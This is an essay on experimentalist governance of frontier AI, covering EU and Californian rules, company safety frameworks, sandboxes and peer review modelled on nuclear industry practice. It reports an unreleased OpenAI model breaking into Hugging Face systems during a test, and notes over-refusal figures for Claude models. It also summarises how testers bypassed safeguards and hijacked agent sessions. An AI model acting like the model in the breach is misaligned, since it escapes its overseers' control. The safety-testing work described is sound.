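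The developer next assesses the model. It gathers outside evidence, tests what the model can do, works out how it might cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It compares the result with its tiers, allowing a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before the model goes on sale. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

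The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The AI Office receives each new version within five business days, with a log of what changed and why.

The developer thus decides where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge its conclusions. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

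### What SB 53 requires

California's law is compulsory and places its fullest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, the security of their model weights, and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. They must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

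No California official can reject a weak plan, whereas the Norwegian system depends on a regulator being able to find the plan itself inadequate. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

Companies have responded by separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official plan under SB 53 and the public summary of its plan under the Code. The company describes it as meeting baseline legal requirements. It keeps a second document, the Preparedness Framework, for its own practices, which may go further. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents and calls its main policy voluntary. A company can therefore revise the more ambitious document without necessarily changing the one the law requires.

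### Three plans for biological weapons

All three leading developers plan for the possibility that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares the first level at which each plan calls for special safeguards.

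| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives such people meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Safeguards | Classifiers that block dangerous answers, access controls, continual testing for ways around them, and security against theft | Protection against misuse before outside release, and security controls | A written case before general release that the risk is acceptable, and security controls |
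| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body |

The companies have similar triggers for adding protections. Between May and August 2025, each added them because a new model had come close to the company's threshold or might have crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they had proof that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule out that it was.

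The plans differ more, and are weaker, at the next level. A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that level be able to keep even well-resourced attackers from reliably bypassing safeguards or misusing stolen weights. It considers this standard necessary for the industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

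OpenAI calls its higher level "Critical" and requires safeguards there even while a model is still in development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI first had to apply the level to cyberattacks on 1 September 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical in *Path to Astra* because, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI knew from its plan that it would need stronger safeguards, but it had to work out many of the details as the model approached the threshold.

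### How the plans have changed

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its revisions. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it admitted several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to rush. This is close to a rolling rule regime, except that Anthropic was reviewing its own departures from the policy.

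A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. It stopped requiring protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders" in the security standard for models above its biological threshold, and eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of users getting past the safeguards posed a far greater danger than the few employees who might be able to steal a model. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody outside the company had to accept it before the change took effect.

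Anthropic made the largest revision to its safety plan in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 kept a strict requirement only for certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it based the change on a forecast about competitors rather than on the results of a trial.

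Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges it better to admit constraints than to leave promises in the policy that the company would not follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. They already had some room to do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Adoption of an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework could also depend on what other developers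 did.

Companies have also tightened their practices, usually after something went wrong. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness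 Framework because it needed a broader approach.

No law required OpenAI to stop training, so the episode is some evidence that firms' plans are not just for show. But the plan also had a serious gap until an accident exposed it.

### Whether the plans are experiments

Differences between plans are useful only if someone can compare the results, but the companies measure different things. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI systems of 2023. If one company announces that its model has crossed a threshold and another does not, outsiders cannot tell whether the second model is safer or the second company set a higher threshold. European water scientists faced the same problem before intercalibration.

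Comparisons are better within a single company. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its "bug bounty", which pays people who discover such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a measure of success, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. Outside testers can add a more independent check. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of that model, with its separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

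The voluntary plans let a company lower its own standards. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to own shares in the company. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the framework's wording that it does not guarantee any particular safety practice. Outsiders may not know who is carrying out a plan. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

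The legal versions are harder to weaken quietly because California requires companies to publish a justification for changes, and the Code requires them to explain changes to the AI Office. Only the European rules give a regulator a basis for rejecting a company's reasons. To reject them with confidence, the AI Office would need to know how well similar safeguards had worked at other companies, which is hard to learn because companies use different thresholds and tests.

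## Trials by states, countries and regulatory sandboxes

A government can also be a local unit if it tries its own law on a problem that other governments share. Americans have defended federalism on these grounds since 1932, when the Supreme Court decided *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The case concerned an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse a licence for a new ice plant if existing plants already met local demand. The majority struck the law down, and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He admitted that nobody knew whether such controls would work, but he thought the court should let Oklahoma find out. He wrote that one courageous state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country".

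Brandeis was writing about the limits of a court's power, and he did not explain how other states would learn from Oklahoma. Someone would have to record what happened to the price and supply of ice, find a similar state without licences, and allow for other differences between the two. Experimentalists give this work to the centre, which Sabel and Simon expect to offer services and incentives that help local units compare their results.

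Dorf and Sabel argue that when Congress hands a problem to the states, it must announce general goals and leave the states important choices about how to reach them, without quietly favouring some methods over others. They say the American welfare reform of the 1990s failed to meet the first requirement because Congress passed the problem on without deliberating enough about what the states should achieve.

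### Why states may experiment too little

Economists make the more basic objection that there may be few results to collect. Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians seeking re-election have less reason to risk a new policy if they can wait and copy a neighbour's success.

Suppose a trial costs $3 million and yields knowledge worth $2 million to each of ten states. A state that runs it alone loses $1 million, so no state runs it, even though the knowledge is worth $20 million to the ten states combined. Lowering the cost to $1 million may not solve the problem. Each state would then gain $1 million by running the trial but $2 million if another state ran it, so all ten might wait.

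States may also choose the wrong trials, as Callander and Harstad (2013) show in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* with a model of two districts. Each district picks a policy and then decides whether to run a trial, at cost k, that might improve it. With probability p, the trial succeeds and adds 1 to the policy's value. After seeing both results, each district can keep its own policy or copy the other's. Copying is less attractive the further the other policy is from the one the district prefers.

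In one of their examples, a trial has a chance p = 1/3 of success and a cost k = 1/4, and a success is worth 1 to each district. A district on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of 1/3 exceeds the cost. But if an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is p(1 − p) = 2/9, which is less than 1/4, so the second district prefers to wait. Either district could use a success, so the second trial would be worth 4/9 to the two together. That is more than its cost, so they are jointly worse off without it.

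In Callander and Harstad's model, each district discourages its neighbour from waiting by choosing a policy the neighbour would not want to copy, even when that is not the policy the district likes best. The districts would learn more from each other if they tried policies that suited both.

### What a centre can do

In the ten-state example, a centre could offer one state a grant of slightly more than 1 to run the trial. It could also collect 0.3 from every state to cover the whole cost, leaving each 1.7 better off. Or it could make states that copy a policy pay the state that tested it. Callander and Harstad find that a suitable payment of this kind can lead two independent districts to run the best possible trials.

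They also consider a centre that lets two districts experiment and later imposes one policy on both. The districts compete to have their policy chosen. This can encourage trials even when most fail, because a success also protects a district from having its neighbour's failed policy forced on it. The advantage disappears in a large federation. With ten districts, leaving them free to choose is better in the model whenever each trial has at least a 10% chance of success.

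A national government might run the trials itself. Wiseman and Owen argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that the US federal government is often better placed to experiment than the states, because free-riding and fear of failure hold the states back. The federal government could, for example, try different policies in different regions. However, *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) uses a model of voting to show that central governments usually experiment too much, while decentralised ones experiment too little.

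Congress can use funding to influence states. Dorf and Sabel recount how it made 5% of federal highway money conditional on a drinking age of 21, and the number of states with that limit rose from sixteen to fifty within four years. In this case, though, Congress used the money to get every state to adopt the same policy.

A law on low-level radioactive waste, which Congress amended in 1985, came closer to the experimentalist design. It made each state responsible for disposing of its waste but let the states choose between building their own sites and joining regional groups. States that met a series of deadlines received payments. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld these incentives but struck down a rule that would have made states that missed the deadline take ownership of the waste. Dorf and Sabel criticise the decision for overlooking how much choice the law gave the states. Still, the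 law achieved little. Hardly any state wanted to host a site, though all wanted sites to exist, and the first new one under the regional system did not open until 2012, in Texas.

### California, New York and the federal override

American states have passed laws on frontier AI despite free-riding. After California enacted SB 53, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's.

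The two laws still differ in how officials learn about problems and respond to them. A developer must report a serious safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, write further rules and publish annual reports. In California, the emergency services office collects incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. The maximum penalty is $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California.

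No federal agency is responsible for comparing how well these laws reduce risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to review state AI laws, but the purpose was to identify those that burdened companies too much. It would also be too early to compare results, because New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The effects of state AI laws will be difficult to compare. If Oklahoma licensed ice plants and Texas did not, an economist could compare ice prices in the two states. But a frontier developer releases the same model in California and New York while obeying both laws, so if it becomes more careful, nobody can tell which law was responsible. Researchers could still study the officials, such as whether New York's shorter deadline and specialised office help its officials find problems that California misses.

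A federal law may prevent the comparison of state laws. In June 2026 six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. An explanatory document from Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that the draft would "federalize".

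The draft would keep much of what those laws do. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft would also provide for regular audits, which SB 53 does not require. If auditors used the same tests at every company, they could supply comparable results, which neither the states nor the companies now produce.

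Trahan's office argues that the federal government can implement these standards better than the states. A developer trains one model for the whole country, which supports this view because that model cannot meet conflicting state demands about training. In practice, a California rule also affects people in Texas and Ohio, who cannot vote in California.

Safety groups oppose the override. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. He pointed out that states have acted on technology for two decades while Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces.

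The draft gives states too little choice by Dorf and Sabel's test, at least over how developers build their models. Its override of state law would expire after three years, but by then Congress would have seen only one set of rules in operation and could not tell whether another would have worked better. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further if they gave their reasons and reported the results. Companies would object that several stricter states could recreate the conflicting demands that a federal law should remove.

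The override would probably destroy less knowledge than one in a field such as welfare, where each state serves different people and researchers can compare the outcomes. The greater loss would be the states' ability to act before Congress does. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's law, which at the time had been in force for only five months, too short a time to show whether it worked.

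### Sandboxes in the EU and Utah

Some governments run smaller trials in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision and adapted rules for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since used them for financial technology.

The AI Act requires every EU member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a joint one. A company agrees a testing plan with the national authority, which advises it on complying with the Act. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act, though the company remains liable for harm to others. At the end of the test, the authority writes a report that can speed up the product's approval. Each authority also reports every year to the AI Office and to a board of national representatives, and these central bodies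 could compare results across sandboxes.

The sandboxes were originally due to open by 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed amendments that moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, so most of the evidence is still to come. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, and used that work to publish 16 guides to complying with the Act.

Utah's programme goes further because it suspends existing laws. A 2024 statute created an Office of AI Policy that can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) describes an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI tool reviews prescription renewal requests. Utah law normally reserves this decision for doctors. For one year, the state will not enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic when the tool renews any of 192 low-risk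 drugs. Patients must still see a doctor for a new prescription, and privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the tool can act alone.

Evidence of the programme's results is thin. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the approach, presents it as a way to collect data for permanent reform but gives no figures on errors or patients' health. The office has influenced one law, a 2025 statute on mental health chatbots. Legislators passed it within months of the first mitigation agreement, so the office's consultations probably influenced it more than trial results did.

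The foundation also warns that agreements with individual companies can lead to favouritism and require too much paperwork to use widely. It recommends that Utah eventually offer the same waiver to any company whose product meets a set performance standard. That would resemble a rolling rule regime, because a successful exception would become a general rule.

Commercial success is weak evidence that a sandbox has worked. Cornelli and colleagues found in 2024 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering Britain's financial sandbox. Investors may have gained confidence in those firms, but the figure does not show whether customers were safer or the regulator improved its rules.

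Even a careful trial of a medical or legal tool reveals little about the severe risks of a frontier model. Suppose Doctronic's tool handled 10,000 renewals without a serious error. The true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since the chance of seeing no errors at that rate would be about 5%. Officials might reasonably accept this for low-risk drugs, especially as doctors make mistakes too. But a general-purpose model might answer a billion requests a day. A harm that occurred once in a million requests would then happen about a thousand times a day, and a trial of 10,000 requests would have a 99% chance of missing it.

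The trial would also include the wrong people, because Doctronic's patients want their usual medicine, whereas the frontier laws address people who want a weapon and models that act outside anyone's control. Some of those dangers arise at the developer, before there is a product to put in a sandbox. Utah can learn from Doctronic how often a doctor disagrees with the tool and who pays when it is wrong, but not whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen.

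### The EU's law as one trial among many

Countries resemble Brandeis's laboratories too, except that they have no national government above them. The "Brussels effect" occurs when companies follow EU rules everywhere because leaving the European market or making a separate product for it would cost too much. Other governments may then copy the rules. The EU's data protection regulation spread in both ways.

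In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum gives reasons to think that the AI Act will have a different kind of influence. Companies can adapt AI applications to each country more easily than they can divide a social network. The Act also requires companies to assess and document their risks, but leaves much of the detail to later standards and codes. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and Crum thinks either arrangement may come to dominate. He expects other governments to watch the results and borrow selectively, and the EU to borrow from them.

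His argument about markets applies better to applications than to frontier models. A hospital product can have a European version, but a developer usually trains one frontier model for all its markets. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses both California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice, is modest evidence of the Brussels effect, although SB 53 is also partly responsible for it.

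Later events support Crum's view that the Act was unfinished. He observed that it barely covered the systemic risks discussed in the wider AI debate, and the Code of Practice has since listed four. The EU has also postponed some of the Act's requirements, but this is weak evidence that it has learned what works. Crum reports that European companies and the US government were pressing the EU to relax its rules, so it may only have given way to that pressure.

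Crum describes experimentalist governance as an arrangement among independent jurisdictions with no central rule-setter. In Sabel and Simon's version, a centre need not dictate rules, but it must organise the comparison of jurisdictions' results. No international body does this for AI laws. The *International AI Safety Report* pools evidence about the technology and its risks, but it doesn't oblige any government to explain its results to the others. Governments therefore face the free-rider problem with no centre to pay for trials.

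### When one country's trial endangers the others

Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories was attractive because a failed experiment would hurt only the state that chose it. Crum does not discuss harm that crosses borders, but such harm is the most serious weakness in treating countries as separate trials for frontier AI. If one country lets developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can download them, and changing that country's law later will not delete the copies. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread just as easily.

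A country also has too little reason to avoid a trial whose dangers fall on others. Suppose a lenient rule brings the country a benefit of 5 but creates an expected harm of 1 there and in each of nine other countries. The country gains 4 and goes ahead, although the ten together lose 5. Free-riding does nothing to discourage such trials, though it does discourage those whose lessons would help other countries.

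When a disaster in one country can spread to others, having more countries test their own rules can increase the risk for everyone. If each of ten countries' rules leaves an independent 1% chance per year of a disaster that would spread to the other nine, all ten face a total annual risk of about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). Even if nine countries eliminated the risk from their own rules, all ten would still face the 1% risk from the tenth.

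Controls on what companies sell offer only partial protection. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market, but the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not yet on the market anywhere.

Spillovers can also help. A safeguard that a developer builds into a model to satisfy the EU may protect users in Brazil, and anyone can read the frameworks that California makes companies publish. A country that tries stricter rules therefore poses little risk to its neighbours, except that dangerous work may move to them. This favours a common minimum standard, with each country free to experiment with stricter rules. Experimentalist regimes often have such minimums, but they usually also have a government that can enforce them.

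Countries would have to agree on the minimum themselves, and it would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a general statement on safe and inclusive AI, but the United States refused. Crum adds that China seems to have become less interested in regulatory cooperation since the success of its company DeepSeek.

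## Comparing results through reporting and peer review

Crum expects many governments to study foreign AI laws, but they are free to ignore what they find. Peer review, the third step of the experimentalist cycle, limits that freedom. It can spread useful ideas, but experimentalists also expect it to hold each local unit to account. Accountability is harder to achieve, because the reviewers must be willing to criticise and the unit must have a reason to listen.

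### Accountability without a settled rule

Governments usually hold officials to account through what economists call a principal–agent relationship. The principal, such as a legislature, decides what it wants, instructs an agent, such as a ministry, and checks whether the agent obeyed. This works only if the principal can recognise success. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that in much of modern regulation nobody can do this, because people learn what the problem is by working on it. An agent that departs from its instructions may be shirking, or may have found something better than the principal had in mind.

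They build on a 2003 study of EU policy by Nicolaides and colleagues, who would leave the agent free to decide but require it to explain its choice and show how it considered the effects on others. The agent would also have to face challenge in court and, preferably, periodic review by peers, the only ones who know enough to judge its explanation.

Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability, meaning accountability that anticipates changes in the rules as people use them. A unit is accountable if it can explain well, given what it now knows, why it pursues the common goal the way it does. Suppose a rule requires power plants to open and inspect a certain pump every three months, but one plant does so only once a year because it has fitted vibration sensors. An ordinary inspector would record a violation. Engineers from other plants would ask which faults the sensors had caught, which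 they had missed, and how often opening the pump damages it. If the answers are good, the rule can change for every plant; otherwise, the plant goes back to quarterly inspections.

The engineers also need to agree on what counts as a good answer. Sabel and Simon trace this part of the theory to Dewey's account of science, in which people who disagree first settle on a procedure for testing their claims.

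### How American nuclear plants review one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has joined. INPO describes its methods in its own part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, including engineers on loan from the utilities for up to two years. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

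Reviewers visit each plant about every two years. A full peer review has traditionally brought 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other plants. They watch the staff at work and put the operators through simulated emergencies. Smaller teams make the visits between full reviews. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, tells the utility's chief executive the results in person, and later checks that the plant has corrected its weaknesses.

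Plants also submit operating data every month. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), a station with three reactors can compare them with one another and with the rest of the industry. INPO's staff search the same data for early signs of decline and give weaker plants more attention.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Poor results can also raise a company's insurance costs, because the utilities' mutual insurer receives the evaluation reports. The public does not see the reports, and INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if it did. However, if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules that a plant has not reported, it makes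 sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

Private criticism has not always been enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board about management's failures, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

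### Why the utilities cooperated

American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. INPO's chief executive testified in 2010 that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. INPO currently puts the median plant's capability factor, the share of its potential output it is able to produce, above 93%. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever. However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says it is struggling to meet its goal of halving consequential events from the 2021 level.

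It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to peer review. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also credits the NRC, the utilities' own safety culture and a greater focus on the most serious risks. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and mergers raised plants' operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed. INPO began special reviews for this kind of corrosion the following year.

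In *Hostages of each other*, a 1994 study based on more than a hundred interviews, the political scientist Joseph Rees nevertheless credits INPO with a large part in the change. His explanation, reflected in the title, is that utility executives believed after Three Mile Island that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

Suppose each of 22 companies has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an accident that would close the whole industry. A company that made its own plants perfectly safe would lower its annual risk of being closed by 0.1 percentage points. If the other 21 companies each cut their risk by a tenth, that company's risk would fall by about twice as much (21 × 0.1% × 0.1 = 0.21 points). It therefore has good reason to lend its best engineers to other companies and to put pressure on a careless one.

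A shared reputation may not be enough by itself to make firms improve. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling attributes the programme's success less to the threat of expulsion than to pressure from executives of leading firms. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American firms in the programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than firms outside it. The programme did not then require independent inspections, whereas the nuclear industry's INPO had inspectors and scores, and a regulator could close plants. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it.

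INPO's membership may not stay complete. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit to rules developed for much larger reactors. The engineer Jack Devanney objects that the big utilities control INPO and do not want to help new competitors, and that INPO's dues are about as high as a plant's liability insurance premium. A start-up that has never run a reactor may also doubt that its future depends on how other companies fare.

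### Europe's Open Method of Coordination

EU governments launched the Open Method of Coordination in March 2000 for subjects such as employment, poverty and pensions. They wanted to act together on these but would not accept common legislation. Under the method, governments agree on goals and often on indicators, report on their own policies, and review one another's reports. In employment, where the practice had begun in 1997, they aimed to have 70% of working-age people in jobs by 2010.

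Sabel and Zeitlin note that participants in the method used "peer review" for two kinds of meeting. Committees of national officials examined each country's plan, and separate programmes let officials study policies that had worked elsewhere. The EU could follow up with a formal recommendation to a government in employment, but not in social inclusion or pensions. Governments did not face anything like a higher insurance premium or the loss of a licence in any of these fields.

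The share of working-age people in jobs rose from about 62% in 2000 to nearly 66% in 2008, then fell to about 64% by 2010 after the financial crisis. These figures are weak evidence of the reviews' effect, because growth and recession affect employment too. Zeitlin and other defenders point to changes in how governments worked. Ministries began to coordinate their plans and collect comparable figures, and governments took up ideas such as helping older people stay in work. An expert group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, concluded in 2004 that the method had fallen far short of expectations. The political scientists Timo Idema and Daniel Kelemen called it a red herring in 2006. *New Governance fatigue?*, which uses the method as its case study, criticises theories of this kind for hiding the role of state administration and suppressing political conflict.

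The dispute is hard to settle because a government that changes a policy after a review may have been planning the change already. Ministers could also cite European advice to win support at home for reforms they wanted anyway. To show that peer review mattered, a researcher would need to find a government that changed a policy because other governments had exposed a weakness in its reasoning.

In 2005 the European Commission proposed narrowing the wider programme to growth and jobs, and replacing much of the comparison among countries with separate talks between the Commission and each government. Campaigners, several governments and the European Parliament got the social goals restored. The participants had revised their framework, as experimentalists recommend, but the revision weakened peer review of economic and employment policy.

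Honest reporting is difficult when the reports can be used against those who make them. Sabel and Zeitlin say governments were reluctant to tell the EU's workplace safety agency about poor enforcement because they feared the Commission would take them to court. An interviewee in a study of the agency said that national representatives wanted their own country portrayed correctly and were hardly interested in other countries' reports. INPO reduces the reluctance to report problems by keeping its reports private, but the public then has to trust a body that utility executives oversee.

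### The 2012 debate

In 2012 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a symposium on a book about the EU that Sabel and Zeitlin had edited. In *Experimentalist governance*, Eckert and Börzel (2012) introduced a debate about the theory's foundations, evidence and legitimacy. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU*, Börzel (2012) questioned whether the theory differed from existing theories of governance, how common experimentalist arrangements were and how they affected policy. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, found the theory useful where EU institutions lack clear authority and governments will not accept a single policy, a narrower set of cases than Sabel and Zeitlin had claimed. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, found it useful for describing policymaking in diverse political systems but thought it gave too little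 weight to representative democracy.

Part of the disagreement concerns hierarchy. If governments explain themselves to one another only because the Commission can threaten them, experimentalism may be ordinary authority with more consultation. Sabel and Zeitlin answered this objection in 2007, writing that in ordinary bargaining under threat, officials could impose a tolerable solution themselves if the talks failed, whereas in an experimentalist regime they have no such solution and their threat works as a penalty default.

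Sabel and Zeitlin held to their broader ambition in their reply to the symposium, subtitled "Common Ground and Persistent Differences", writing that representative democracy "cannot simply be extended but needs to be reconceived". The political scientist Martin Rhodes quotes that sentence as a sign that conviction might bias the evidence. He does so in *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, his review of a later book, edited by Zeitlin, on how the EU spreads its rules abroad. Most of the book's contributors found only fragments of the experimentalist design. One called experimentalism in the EU's relations with its neighbours an empty shell, and another warned that an institution can look experimentalist without working that way.

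### Who has examined AI models, and what changed

AI governance has parts of both systems. In November 2024, government AI institutes from several countries began testing models jointly, starting with an openly available one from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and they have worked on common methods in later rounds. The exercises compare testers more than developers, and no company has to answer for the results.

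Institutes have had more effect when they tested a company's product with the company's cooperation. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, with access to prototype safeguards and a version of the model without its usual refusals. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them. Anthropic gave the two institutes similar access and redesigned part of its safeguards after the institutes found a general way around them.

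OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to peer review in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards for the tests but did not hand over model weights or training data. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude models in most of Anthropic's tests.

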